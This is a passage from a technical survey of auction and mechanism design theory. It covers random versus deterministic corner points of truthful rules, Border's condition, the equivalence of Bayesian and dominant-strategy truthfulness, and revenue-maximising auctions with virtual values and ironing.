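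Papadimitriou and Pierrakos use a similar graph to find the best deterministic auction for two bidders. Each vertex represents a win for one bidder at one profile, and each edge joins two wins that monotonicity makes incompatible, such as a win for bidder 1 at (3, 4) and a win for bidder 2 at (4, 3). Every edge joins wins by different bidders, so the graph is bipartite and has no odd rings.

### Odd rings and perfect graphs

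Whether random corner points exist now depends on the shape of the graph. In a ring of seven vertices, each joined only to its two neighbours, the constraints allow a weight of ½ on every vertex. As with the ring of nine, no mixture of edge-free sets gives these weights, because each such set contains at most three of the seven vertices.

Graph theorists describe the general case by colouring the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Each colour marks an edge-free set, and if k colours are enough, a weight of 1/k on every vertex is the average of the k sets. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two, so a clique of k vertices needs k colours. Difficulties arise when a graph needs more colours than its largest clique has vertices. The largest cliques in the ring of seven have two vertices, but the ring needs three colours because two cannot alternate around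 an odd ring.

A graph is perfect if this never happens, either in the whole graph or in any part left after removing vertices. In 1975, Václav Chvátal proved that a graph is perfect exactly when every weighting that gives each clique a total of at most 1 is a mixture of edge-free sets. In 2006, Maria Chudnovsky and co-authors published the strong perfect graph theorem, that a graph is perfect exactly when neither it nor its complement has an odd hole. An odd hole is a ring with an odd number of vertices, at least five, and no edges between vertices that are not neighbours on the ring. The complement has edges exactly where the original graph has none.

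Chvátal's theorem applies to the graph of commitments because the commitments in each clique all apply at a single profile. If three commitments are to different bidders and each pair of them clashes, the reports they require agree, so all three apply at the same profile. The limit on cliques is then the same as feasibility, so all corner points of the auction class are deterministic exactly when its graph of commitments is perfect. In the counterexample of Dobzinski and colleagues, the nine rows are commitments that form an odd hole.

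### Allocation without payments

Niemeyer and Preusser use these theorems to study a principal who can give a good to one of several agents or keep it, but can't charge for it. Their examples include research grants and social aid. Every agent wants the good and has private information, called a type, which may concern the other agents' merits as well as their own. The principal wants to use what the agents know about one another.

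Without payments, an agent would make whichever report gave the best chance of winning, so a rule is truthful in dominant strategies only if an agent's report never changes their own chance, though it may change the chances of others. A commitment therefore specifies only an agent and the others' reports, and it applies whatever that agent reports. Niemeyer and Preusser describe the resulting trade-off: at any profile where the principal commits to an agent, that agent's report can't help to choose among the others.

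One solution is to appoint some agents as jurors, who can never win, and use their reports to decide which of the remaining agents gets the good. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that with two agents, every truthful rule is a mixture of such jury rules. If each of the two has k possible types, there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 deterministic truthful rules. Agent 2's type can determine whether agent 1 gets the good in 2ᵏ ways, and agent 1's type can determine whether agent 2 gets it in 2ᵏ ways. Both counts include the rule that never gives the good away, so the total is one less than their sum.

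They next prove that, if every agent has at least two types, random corner points exist exactly when there are at least three agents and at least one of them has three or more types. To prove existence, they construct a ring of seven commitments. Agents 1 and 2 have types 1 and 2, and agent 3 has types 1, 2 and 3. In the table, 211 is the profile in which agent 1 reports 2 and the others report 1. In each row, the named agent gets the item with probability one half at every profile that matches the other two reports.

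| Row | Agent | Reports of the other two | Profiles on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | agent 2: 1, agent 3: 1 | 111, 211 |
| 2 | 2 | agent 1: 2, agent 3: 1 | 211, 221 |
| 3 | 3 | agent 1: 2, agent 2: 2 | 221, 222 |
| 4 | 1 | agent 2: 2, agent 3: 2 | 222, 122 |
| 5 | 3 | agent 1: 1, agent 2: 2 | 122, 123 |
| 6 | 2 | agent 1: 1, agent 3: 3 | 123, 113 |
| 7 | 3 | agent 1: 1, agent 2: 1 | 113, 111 |

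At the seven profiles on the ring, the good always goes to one of two agents. At 112, 121 and 223 one agent gets it with probability 1/2, and at 212 and 213 no agent gets it. The argument for the ring of nine applies here too, so this rule is a corner point.

When agents 1 and 2 both report 1, agent 3 wins with probability ½ whatever agent 3 reports. The other half of the probability goes to agent 1 if agent 3 reports 1, goes to agent 2 if agent 3 reports 3, and stays with the principal if agent 3 reports 2. A deterministic rule cannot use agent 3's report in this way at a profile where agent 3 wins.

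No smaller odd ring exists in this setting. An odd ring needs at least three agents, one of whom has three or more types, for the reasons given for the ring of nine. Each step around a ring changes one agent's report, and the ring must return to where it started, so every agent in it appears at least twice. An odd ring therefore has at least six commitments and, since the number is odd, at least seven.

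Niemeyer and Preusser prove that if a corner point is random, its commitments with weights strictly between 0 and 1 fall into connected groups, each of which contains an odd hole. Conversely, a rule whose weights are all 0, ½ or 1 is a corner point if every such group contains an odd hole.

### How common random corner points are

Deterministic rules also become a vanishing share of the corner points as the agents' types multiply, for any fixed number of agents from three upwards. If there are n agents and each has at least m types, where m is 6 or more, the total number of corner points is at least

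1 + (m − 2)/(3(n + 1)⁹)

times the number of deterministic rules.

Niemeyer and Preusser divide the types into blocks of three and find an odd ring of nine commitments in each block. For each ring and each deterministic rule, they construct a random corner point. They put a weight of ½ on the ring's commitments and drop the rule's other commitments at the nine profiles where neighbours on the ring meet. Any remaining commitment that clashes with the ring gets a weight of ½, and the rest keep a weight of 1. Two deterministic rules can lead to the same random corner point only if they agree at every profile other than these nine. Each of the nine profiles has at most n + 1 outcomes, so at most (n + 1)⁹ rules lead to the same point. This bound stays fixed as the number of types grows, while the number of rings increases.

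The bound is loose. With three agents, it guarantees at least as many random corner points as deterministic ones only when each agent has 786,434 types or more. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and random corner points may become as numerous as deterministic ones with far fewer types.

### The dividing line for auctions

Niemeyer and Preusser's rules are also auction rules, because a rule is monotone if no bidder's report ever changes their own chance of winning. The cyclic rule with a cutoff of 5 is an example.

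These rules form a face of the auction class, meaning a subset that contains both members of any mixture that lies in it. With the rivals' reports fixed, monotonicity means that a bidder's winning probability at their highest value minus their winning probability at their lowest is never negative. If all these differences are zero for a mixture of two auction rules, then the differences for the two rules average to zero. None is negative, so all of them are zero and both rules belong to the subset.

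A corner point of a face is also a corner point of the whole set, just as the ends of a polygon's side are corners of the polygon. If a rule at a corner point of the face were a mixture of two other auction rules, both would lie in the face, and the rule would not be a corner point of the face. Niemeyer and Preusser's random corner points are therefore also corner points of the auction class.

This, together with the splitting theorems of Dobzinski and colleagues, gives the dividing line for auctions in which every bidder has at least two possible values.

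- With two bidders, or with two possible values for every bidder, every rule is a mixture of deterministic ones, so all corner points are deterministic.
- With three or more bidders, at least one of whom has three or more possible values, the class has random corner points.

The ring of nine uses three values for each bidder, but the ring of seven uses only three for one bidder and two for each of the others. A bidder whose value the seller knows does not count towards the three bidders. No truthfulness condition limits when this bidder wins, so the seller can give them any of the winning probability not given to the others.

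The boundary between settings with and without random corner points stays the same if the seller may charge less than the largest payments. In settings without them, the mixtures given by the splitting theorems reproduce every payment as well as every probability. In the other settings, a mechanism whose allocation rule is a random corner point can only be a mixture of mechanisms with that same allocation rule, whatever they charge.

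When values fill a range, three bidders are enough for a random corner point. The seller can round each report down to one of finitely many values and apply a rule that is a random corner point for those values. To see that the rounded rule is a corner point, suppose it is a mixture of two rules, and choose one value from each rounding interval for each bidder. On the chosen values, both rules must agree with the original corner point, because a corner point is not a mixture of two different rules. Every profile of values is covered by some such choice, so both rules agree with the rounded rule everywhere. With two bidders, no random rule is a corner point. Splitting the uniform draw r from the two-bidder construction at one of the rule's fractional winning probabilities for bidder 1 (or at 1 minus one of bidder 2's) gives two different rules whose mixture is the original rule.

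The same argument does not prove that the share of deterministic rules vanishes in auctions. The corner points on the face do not determine how many deterministic corner points lie elsewhere, and there can be many. With two bidders and four values each, only 31 of the 19,246 deterministic rules are on the face. The argument also requires that only n commitments apply at each profile. In an auction, a high report meets more thresholds as the number of possible values grows, so (n + 1)⁹ no longer limits how many deterministic rules lead to the same random corner point.

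## Average winning probabilities under dominant-strategy and Bayesian truthfulness

A bidder who does not know the rivals' reports has to evaluate a mechanism by averaging over them. Suppose the bidders' values are independent. Bidder i's interim winning probability, X_i(v), is the chance of winning after reporting v, averaged over the others' values when they report truthfully. The interim payment, P_i(v), is the same average of p_i. For example, in a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v wins when the rival's value is below v, so X_i(v) = v and P_i(v) = v²/2.

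A mechanism is BIC if

v X_i(v) − P_i(v) ≥ v X_i(w) − P_i(w)

for every bidder, true value v and lie w. This is the DSIC inequality with averages in place of x_i and p_i, so Myerson's lemma applies again, in the form in which he first proved it. X_i must never fall as v rises, and P_i follows from X_i by the payment formula. The winning probability x_i can still fall against some rival reports, as long as it rises enough against others.

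Two mechanisms with the same interim winning probabilities give the same expected welfare, which is the expected value of the item to whoever gets it. They also give the seller the same expected revenue if a bidder with value zero pays nothing in either mechanism.

### Which averages one item allows

It is convenient to describe a bidder by a quantile instead of a value. A bidder's quantile q is the probability that a random draw from their value distribution is lower than their actual value, so a bidder with the median value has a quantile of ½. If the distribution is continuous, quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. X_i(q) now denotes bidder i's interim probability of winning when their quantile is q.

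With a single item, some sets of rising interim winning probabilities are impossible. Suppose a seller with two bidders wants anyone in the top half of their distribution to win for certain. Each bidder would then win half the time, so the item would always sell to someone in the top half. But the chance that at least one bidder is in the top half is only ¾. If the seller treats the bidders alike, a bidder in the top half can win with probability at most ¾ on average, by always beating a rival in the bottom half and beating one in the top half with probability ½.

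Border's condition applies this comparison to every list of cutoffs q_1, …, q_n:

∫_{q_1}^1 X_1(z) dz + … + ∫_{q_n}^1 X_n(z) dz ≤ 1 − q_1 × … × q_n.

The left side is the probability that the item goes to a bidder above their own cutoff, and the right side is the probability that there is such a bidder, so the inequality is necessary. It is also sufficient, meaning that if nondecreasing interim chances satisfy it for every list of cutoffs, some allocation rule for one item produces them. Kim Border proved this in 1991 for bidders who are alike and extended it in 2007 to bidders who differ. When all bidders have the same distribution and the same interim chances, it is enough to check lists that give every bidder the same cutoff q, and the condition becomes n ∫_q^1 X(z) dz ≤ 1 − qⁿ for every q. kcb credits this version to Matthews.

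Liu and colleagues explain that equality at some list of cutoffs means the item goes to a bidder above their cutoff whenever there is one. In a second-price auction with n bidders, X(q) = qⁿ⁻¹, and both sides are equal at every common cutoff. The highest bidder must therefore always win, so no other allocation rule has the same interim chances.

### Replacing Bayesian by dominant-strategy truthfulness

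Border's condition guarantees that some allocation rule produces the averages, but that rule may not be monotone for every list of rival reports. Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved that a monotone one always exists. For every BIC mechanism, there is a DSIC mechanism with the same interim winning probabilities and interim payments, so each bidder's interim gain at every value is the same in both mechanisms.

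*On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extended the result to many settings beyond auctions and to values with gaps between them. The paper illustrates its method with two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or a high value. The table gives a bidder's chance of winning.

| Own value | Rival's value is low | Rival's value is high | Average |
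|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ½ | ¼ | ⅜ |
| High | ¼ | ½ | ⅜ |

The average does not depend on the bidder's report, so the rule is BIC if the bidder's payment is the same for every report. It is not DSIC, because a higher report lowers the chance of winning against a low rival. The seller can subtract some ε from both cells with ½ and add it to both cells with ¼ without changing the averages. Among the resulting rules, Gershkov and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared winning probabilities. That rule has ε = ⅛, so a bidder wins with probability ⅜ in every cell. It is monotone, so it can be part of a DSIC mechanism.

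Minimising the sum of squares works in general. To see why, suppose first that all values are equally likely. Suppose also that, in the rule with the smallest sum of squares, a bidder's chance of winning falls when their report rises from v to v′ against some list of rival reports r. Their average chance does not fall, so their chance must rise from v to v′ against some other list r′. When the rivals report r or r′, the seller could occasionally swap the bidder's reports, treating v as v′ and v′ as v. She can set the frequency of swaps for each list so that the changes cancel in this bidder's averages. The rivals' averages do not change either, because v and v′ are equally likely. But each swap moves two unequal probabilities closer together, which lowers the sum of squares. This contradicts the rule having the smallest sum, so no such fall can occur. Gershkov and colleagues extend the argument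 to other distributions.

The replacement also leaves the seller's expected revenue and the probability of a sale unchanged. If bidders never expect to lose by taking part in the BIC mechanism, given their beliefs about the others, then a truthful bidder never loses in the DSIC mechanism, whatever the others report.

The allocation at a particular profile can change, though. In the example, the original rule always sells the item when the two values are equal and sells it with probability ½ when they differ, while the replacement sells it with probability ¾ at every profile.

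The match also holds only for the distribution that the seller used to construct the replacement. If four in five bidders actually have a low value, a low report wins with probability 0.45 on average under the original rule and a high report with probability 0.3, so the rule is no longer even BIC. The replacement is still DSIC, but its average winning probabilities stay at 0.375.

### Where this equivalence fails

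The result relies on independent private values, on gains that are linear in the value, and on each bidder having a single private number. Gershkov and colleagues show by example that it can fail without these assumptions. (Correlated values are a matter for the choice of the best mechanism.)

In one example, two bidders each receive a private signal that is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and each values the item at their own signal plus twice the other's. The best BIC rule gives the winner an average value of 16.875. Because each bidder's value depends on the other's signal, the counterpart of DSIC is ex post truthfulness, and the best rule that satisfies it gives the winner an average of 16.5.

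In another example, a seller has two units of a good and there are two bidders. Each bidder has one value for the first unit and another for the second, and the possible pairs are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 3), all equally likely. The best BIC mechanism earns 191/45 on average, slightly more than the best DSIC mechanism, which earns 190/45.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, found exactly when the equivalence holds for a fixed, finite set of types and prizes. It holds in every possible environment with independent types if and only if a type's utility u from a prize can be written as

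u(type, prize) = M(type) × f(prize) + m(type) + g(prize).

Types can therefore differ in how they trade off prizes only through one number, M. A single-item auction has only two prizes, winning and losing. M is the bidder's value, and f is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With two prizes, the condition always holds, and so does the equivalence. The smallest case in which the equivalence can fail has three types and three prizes, where almost every utility function violates the condition.

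With more than two outcomes, matching the bidders' interim gains may also be easier than matching their interim chances of each outcome. Gershkov and colleagues consider two people who may get a tunnel, a bridge or neither. They give a BIC rule for which some DSIC mechanism produces the same interim gains, but none produces the same interim chances of a tunnel and of a bridge.

### Replacing lotteries by deterministic rules

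A seller can also remove the lottery from a mechanism without changing the averages. In *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms*, Chen, He and colleagues (2019) proved that if types are independent and their distributions are atomless (no single type has positive probability), every BIC mechanism has a deterministic counterpart that is also BIC and has the same interim chances, interim gains and expected surplus. The result covers multidimensional types and cases where one bidder's value depends on what another knows.

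The other bidders' values can serve as the random draw. Suppose a seller with two bidders wants to give the item away by tossing a fair coin. She can instead ask for both quantiles, add them and keep the fractional part of the sum. Bidder 1 gets the item if the result is below ½, and bidder 2 gets it otherwise. Whatever a bidder reports, the other's quantile is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bidder wins half the time and has no reason to lie.

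The deterministic rule is BIC but not DSIC, because a bidder who knew the other's report could gain by lying. If bidder 2 reports 0.3, bidder 1 wins with a report below 0.2 or at least 0.7, and loses otherwise. With a quantile of 0.5, bidder 1 would do better to report 0.1 than to report truthfully.

The example also shows why the distributions must be atomless. If each bidder had only one possible value, the reports would be the same in every sale, so a deterministic rule would always choose the same winner.

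### Why the two replacements do not combine

A seller can give two bidders equal chances of winning, whatever their values, by tossing a coin, which is DSIC, or by using the rule that adds quantiles, which is deterministic. No mechanism that does this is both DSIC and deterministic. Under a deterministic DSIC rule, if a bidder's interim chance of winning is the same at every value, that bidder's report never affects whether they win, ignoring events of probability zero. Bidder 1 therefore wins whenever bidder 2's report lies in some set A, and bidder 2 wins whenever bidder 1's report lies in some set B. If each bidder sometimes wins, neither set is empty, so both would win when bidder 1's report is in B and bidder 2's is in A, which is impossible with a single item.

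Yang and Yang (2025) prove in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* that this conflict is general when there are two agents and two alternatives, such as building a bridge or not. Each agent has one private number, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. A BIC mechanism then gives the same interim gains and expected surplus as a deterministic DSIC mechanism only if the two make the same decision at almost every profile.

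An auction with two bidders in which the item always sells fits this setting, because the only alternatives are that bidder 1 gets the item or that bidder 2 does. The argument below is for such an auction.

1. Take a deterministic DSIC auction that always sells. For any given q_1, bidder 2 wins above some threshold, so bidder 1 wins when q_2 is below it. Quantiles are uniform, so that threshold equals X_1(q_1).
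2. Give each profile the score X_1(q_1) − q_2. The score is positive where bidder 1 wins and negative where bidder 2 wins.
3. Multiply the score at each profile by bidder 1's chance of winning there, and average over all profiles. No allocation rule, random or not, has a higher average than this auction, since it gives bidder 1 the item exactly where the score is positive.
4. The score is a function of q_1 minus a function of q_2, so the average depends only on the interim chances. Any mechanism with the same interim chances therefore has the same average, and it must also give bidder 1 the item wherever the score is positive and bidder 2 the item wherever it is negative.

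The averages thus determine the whole allocation rule. Yang and Yang conclude that, in this setting, replacing BIC mechanisms with DSIC ones requires lotteries, and removing lotteries requires mechanisms that are not DSIC. Chen and colleagues had already given an example of a random mechanism with no deterministic DSIC counterpart. With two agents and two alternatives, a mechanism has such a counterpart only if the two already make the same decisions.

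For more than two agents but still two alternatives, Yang and Yang prove a narrower result, which covers mechanisms that uniquely maximise some linear objective, such as efficiency or revenue.

The restriction to two alternatives matters for auctions, because a seller who may keep the item has a third. In an example by Gershkov and colleagues, two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller gives the item to the higher bidder only if the values differ by at most 0.4. Gershkov and colleagues imagine a regulator who blocks an innovation when it would give one firm too large an advantage. A bidder with value 0.3 wins against rivals below 0.3, and a bidder with value 0.9 wins against rivals between 0.5 and 0.9. The interim chance of winning for a bidder with value v is the smaller of v and 0.4, which never falls as v rises, so the rule is BIC. It is not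 DSIC, because against a rival at 0.3 a bidder wins with a report of 0.6 but loses with a report of 0.8.

Minimising the sum of squares gives a random DSIC rule in which each bidder wins with probability v or 0.4, whichever is smaller, whatever the rival reports. A deterministic DSIC rule has the same average winning probabilities. It gives the item to the higher bidder if the lower value is below 0.4, and otherwise leaves it unsold. At (0.9, 0.8), the original rule sells to bidder 1, the random rule gives each bidder a 0.4 chance, and the deterministic rule leaves the item unsold. All three rules have the same averages, and each sells with probability 0.64 overall.

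### Two bidders: the deterministic version of Border's condition

Some interim chances are therefore within reach of deterministic DSIC auctions and others are not, even when Border's condition holds. Liu and colleagues find the dividing line for two bidders with continuous distributions whose interim chances strictly increase. A deterministic DSIC auction with interim chances X_1 and X_2 exists if and only if

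X_2(X_1(q)) ≤ q for every q from 0 to 1.

The left side is bidder 2's interim probability of winning when bidder 2's quantile equals X_1(q). If the item always sells, the two sides must be equal.

The proof plots q_1 on the horizontal axis of a square and q_2 on the vertical axis. In a deterministic DSIC auction, bidder 2 wins above a threshold in each column, so all of bidder 1's wins in that column lie below the threshold. Moving them to the bottom of the column creates no overlap with bidder 2's wins and leaves every interim chance of winning unchanged. Bidder 1 now wins wherever q_2 is below X_1(q_1). Moving bidder 2's wins to the left end of each row has the same effect, so bidder 2 wins wherever q_1 is below X_2(q_2).

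The two regions must not overlap. The point (q, X_1(q)) lies on the upper edge of bidder 1's region, and in the row through that point, bidder 2's region runs from the left-hand end to X_2(X_1(q)). If X_2(X_1(q)) were greater than q, bidder 2's region would extend into bidder 1's. Conversely, if the regions do not overlap, they define a deterministic DSIC auction with the required winning probabilities.

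In the second-price auction, X_1(q) = X_2(q) = q, so the two sides are equal and the item always sells. If each bidder's price is instead twice the other's report, and values are uniform between zero and a common maximum, then X_1(q) = X_2(q) = q/2. The left side is then q/4, which is below q, and the item often goes unsold.

Now suppose the seller tosses a fair coin. On heads she runs a second-price auction, and on tails she gives the item to bidder 1 for nothing. Bidder 1's interim chance is X_1(q) = (1 + q)/2 and bidder 2's is X_2(q) = q/2, so

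X_2(X_1(q)) = (1 + q)/4.

This is greater than q whenever q is below ⅓. No deterministic DSIC auction has these interim chances. For example, bidder 1 at q_1 = 0.25 would have to win against every q_2 below 0.625, and bidder 2 at q_2 = 0.6 would have to win against every q_1 below 0.3, so both would have to win the single item at (0.25, 0.6).

The coin toss is DSIC. Like every two-bidder DSIC mechanism, it is a mixture of deterministic DSIC auctions, and it needs only two. The condition implies only that no single deterministic auction has the same averages.

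Yang and Yang's form of Border's condition allows an exact comparison. Let Y_2(q) be the quantile at which bidder 2's interim chance equals q, or 1 if the chance never gets that high. Liu and colleagues' condition is equivalent to X_1(q) ≤ Y_2(q) for every q. For random mechanisms, the area under X_1 from q to 1 need only be no greater than the area under Y_2 from q to 1, for every q. In the coin example, X_1(0.2) is 0.6 and Y_2(0.2) is 0.4, so the pointwise condition fails. The areas from 0.2 to 1 are 0.64 under X_1 and 0.71 under Y_2, so the area condition holds at q = 0.2, as it does at every other q.

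### Matching only the totals

A seller may not need to match each bidder's interim winning probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that if both bidders' values come from the same distribution, two auctions have the same expected revenue and welfare whenever the bidders' interim winning probabilities have the same sum at every quantile.

For the fair coin, the total is (1 + q)/2 + q/2 = q + ½. A deterministic DSIC auction reaches this total if bidder 2 wins when q_2 exceeds q_1 by more than ½ and bidder 1 wins otherwise. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, this is a second-price auction with 0.5 added to bidder 1's report. Both this auction and the coin toss yield an average welfare of 7/12 and an average revenue of 1/6.

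Changing the coin's probabilities can make even the totals unreachable. Suppose the seller runs the second-price auction with probability ¾ and gives the item to bidder 1 with probability ¼. The total is then 0.25 + 1.5q, and the item always sells. Liu and colleagues work upwards from the lowest quantile to show that no deterministic DSIC auction has this total.

At quantile 0, only one bidder can have a positive chance of winning. If bidder 1 wins with the lowest value against some report of bidder 2, then bidder 1 wins against that report with any value, so bidder 2 can never win with that report or a lower one. Suppose bidder 1 has the positive chance, which must be 0.25. Bidder 2 then never wins with a quantile up to 0.25, so bidder 1's chance at 0.25 must equal the whole total there, 0.625. Bidder 2 with a quantile of 0.625 therefore beats exactly the quantiles of bidder 1 below 0.25,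 and the argument continues in the same way.

| Quantile q | Required total | Bidder 2's chance | Bidder 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.1875 | 0.25 | 0.9375 |
| 0.9375 | 1.65625 | 0.625 | 1.03125 |

The last entry is a probability above 1, which is impossible. The same argument applies if bidder 2 has the positive chance at quantile 0.

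### Three bidders with constant chances

With three bidders, Liu and colleagues solve the case in which each bidder i wins with the same average probability c_i at every value. A deterministic DSIC auction with these chances exists if and only if

1 − c_1 − c_2 − c_3 ≥ 2√(c_1 c_2 c_3).

The left side is the probability that the item goes unsold. A lottery requires only c_1 + c_2 + c_3 ≤ 1, but a deterministic DSIC auction must leave the item unsold with at least the probability on the right side.

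As with two bidders, constant chances imply that a bidder's own report never affects whether that bidder wins, so the other two reports decide it. If bidder 1 can win when bidder 2 reports b and bidder 3 reports c, then bidder 3 can never win when bidder 2 reports b. Otherwise bidder 3 would win against b for some report a of bidder 1, and both would win at (a, b, c).

Each bidder's reports therefore split into those that can help one rival and those that can help the other. Let y_1 be the share of bidder 2's reports that can help bidder 1, y_2 the share of bidder 3's reports that can help bidder 2, and y_3 the share of bidder 1's reports that can help bidder 3. Bidder 1 needs a helpful report from each rival, so c_1 is at most y_1(1 − y_2). Likewise, c_2 is at most y_2(1 − y_3), and c_3 is at most y_3(1 − y_1). Liu and colleagues derive their condition by eliminating the y's from these inequalities.

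If all three chances equal c, multiplying the three inequalities shows that c³ is at most the product of y_1(1 − y_1), y_2(1 − y_2) and y_3(1 − y_3). Each of these factors is at most ¼, so c is at most ¼, whereas a lottery can give each bidder ⅓.

The seller attains ¼ by setting every share to ½. This gives the cyclic rule from the section on threshold prices, with the medians as cutoffs, so bidder 1 gets the item if bidder 2 is below their median and bidder 3 is above theirs. The item goes unsold when all three bidders are on the same side of their medians, which happens a quarter of the time. A deterministic rule that is only BIC can raise each bidder's winning probability to ⅓. The seller adds the three quantiles, takes the fractional part of the sum, and gives the item to bidder 1, 2 or 3 if it is in the lowest, middle or highest third, respectively.

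Unequal chances can keep the item from going unsold, but only if one bidder never wins. If c_3 is 0, the other two can have ½ each, with bidder 3's report deciding which of them wins. Bidder 3 is then a juror of the kind Niemeyer and Preusser describe. Giving the juror even a small chance of winning means the item often goes unsold. If c_3 is 0.04 and the other two chances are equal, each can be at most 0.4, and the item goes unsold 16% of the time. The seller reaches this limit with shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for y_1, y_2 and y_3.

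### Revenue and welfare when values have gaps

The gap between deterministic BIC and deterministic DSIC auctions can also affect revenue and welfare. Liu and colleagues consider two buyers whose values are independently 1, 10 or 100, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. By checking every deterministic allocation rule, they find that a deterministic BIC auction achieves a welfare of 96.2275 with a revenue of 85, but no deterministic DSIC auction does. No deterministic BIC auction improves on either figure without lowering the other.

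Four allocation rules do. They differ only in who wins when the two values are equal, and in each of them the same buyer wins at (1, 1) and at (10, 10). This is one of them:

| Buyer 2's value | Buyer 1's value is 1 | Buyer 1's value is 10 | Buyer 1's value is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer 1 | unsold | buyer 1 |
| 10 | unsold | buyer 1 | buyer 1 |
| 100 | buyer 2 | buyer 2 | buyer 2 |

Buyer 1's interim chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2 for values of 1, 10 and 100. These chances rise with the value, so the rule is BIC with average payments of 0.05, 1.05 and 6.05. Buyer 2 wins only with a value of 100, and then always pays 100. Buyer 1 contributes 5 to the expected revenue and buyer 2 contributes 80. The rule is not DSIC, because it is the non-monotone rule rejected in the section on threshold prices.

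A randomised DSIC mechanism has the same averages, as the equivalence of BIC and DSIC implies. The seller offers the item to buyer 2 at 100. If buyer 2 declines, the seller offers it to buyer 1 at a random price of 1, 10 or 100, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Buyer 2's value is below 100 with probability 0.2, and buyer 1 then wins with probability ¼, ¾ or 1, depending on their value. Buyer 1's average winning probabilities are therefore 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2.

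The separation in this example is small. Suppose the seller again offers the item to buyer 2 at 100, but then sets buyer 1's price at 100 if buyer 2 reports 1 and at 10 if buyer 2 reports 10. This auction is deterministic and DSIC. Its welfare is 96.225, lower by 0.0025, and its revenue is 85.425, higher by 0.425.

The separation can also disappear when values fill a range. Liu and colleagues prove that if the distributions are regular, as uniform distributions are, deterministic DSIC auctions reach every undominated pair of revenue and welfare that random BIC auctions reach. A pair is undominated if no random BIC auction gives more of one without giving less of the other. If the bidders also have the same distribution and it meets a further condition on its shape, as every uniform distribution does, deterministic DSIC auctions reach all the pairs that random BIC auctions reach. For uniform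 values, some deterministic DSIC auction therefore has the same revenue and welfare as the three-to-one coin toss, even though none has the same total chances at every value.

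## The best mechanism in the class for a given goal

Some extreme point of the class always maximizes expected revenue, but with three or more bidders that point may be a randomized mechanism. If the bidders' values are independent, some deterministic DSIC mechanism earns as much as any randomized mechanism, including those that are only BIC. If the values are correlated, a randomized mechanism may earn more than any deterministic one, though nobody knows exactly how much more.

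### Virtual values

Let F be the distribution function of a bidder's value and f its density. With the rivals' reports fixed and p(0) = 0, a bidder with value v pays v x(v) − ∫_0^v x(z) dz. To average this over v, consider how often the payment formula deducts each part of the integral. The part at z lowers the payment of every bidder whose value is above z, which has probability 1 − F(z). The average payment is therefore

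∫ x(z) [z f(z) − (1 − F(z))] dz.

This is the average of φ(v) x(v), where

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Economists call φ(v) the virtual value. It measures how revenue changes when the seller lowers a posted price just enough to serve bidders with value v. The new buyers pay about v, but everyone with a higher value now pays slightly less.

The seller's expected revenue thus equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the item. Myerson derived this for interim probabilities and payments, so it holds for every BIC mechanism in which a bidder with the lowest value gains nothing. Leaving that bidder a gain only lowers revenue. At each profile, the seller can do no better than to give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to keep it if all virtual values are negative.

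A distribution is regular if its virtual value φ never falls as v rises. If all the distributions are regular, this rule is a score rule with virtual values as scores. It is therefore deterministic and DSIC, and no BIC mechanism earns more expected revenue, even with lotteries.

For a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, φ(v) = v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below ½. With two such bidders, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of ½. It earns 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without the reserve. The difference comes from two cases:

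- Both values are below ½ with probability ¼. The seller then loses a sale at an average price of 1/6, which costs 1/24.
- Exactly one value is below ½ with probability ½. The price then rises from ¼ on average to ½, which adds 1/8.

The net gain is 1/8 − 1/24 = 1/12.

If bidder 2's value is instead uniform between 0 and 2, the virtual values are 2v_1 − 1 and 2v_2 − 2. They rank the bidders the same way as v_1 − 0.5 and v_2 − 1, the scores in an earlier example, which handicap bidder 2 by 0.5. The handicap makes bidder 2, who is likely to have a high value, pay more. This auction earns 31/48 (about 0.65) on average, compared with about 0.42 for the second-price auction.

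### Ironing and finite sets of values

When a bidder has finitely many possible values, the virtual value of v is the change in posted-price revenue from lowering the price from the next higher value to v, divided by the probability of v. The table shows a bidder whose virtual value does not always rise with v.

| Value | Probability | Revenue from posting this price | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
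|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

If the seller ranked bidders by the virtual values in the fourth column, a bidder could win with a value of 4 and lose with 5, which is not monotone. Myerson's ironing replaces the virtual values of 4 and 5 with their probability-weighted average, (0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.5)/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Revenue calculated from the ironed values is correct for a rule that treats 4 and 5 alike, and too high for a monotone rule that favours 5. Ranking by ironed virtual values maximises this calculated revenue and treats 4 and 5 alike, so no monotone rule can earn more.

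With two such bidders, the ironed values give an expected revenue of 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 1.43 = 5.8. The seller can earn this by tossing a coin whenever the ironed values tie, or by always favouring bidder 1 in a tie. In the second case, bidder 1 faces a price of 10 if bidder 2 reports 10 and a price of 4 otherwise, and the seller offers the item to bidder 2 at 10 if bidder 1 reports less than 10. The expected revenue is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, so ironing does not require a lottery.

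Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that for finite sets of values, there is always a revenue-maximising mechanism that is deterministic and DSIC. They needed a separate proof because Myerson's uses calculus, and results for discrete values do not follow from the continuous case.

### Goals other than revenue

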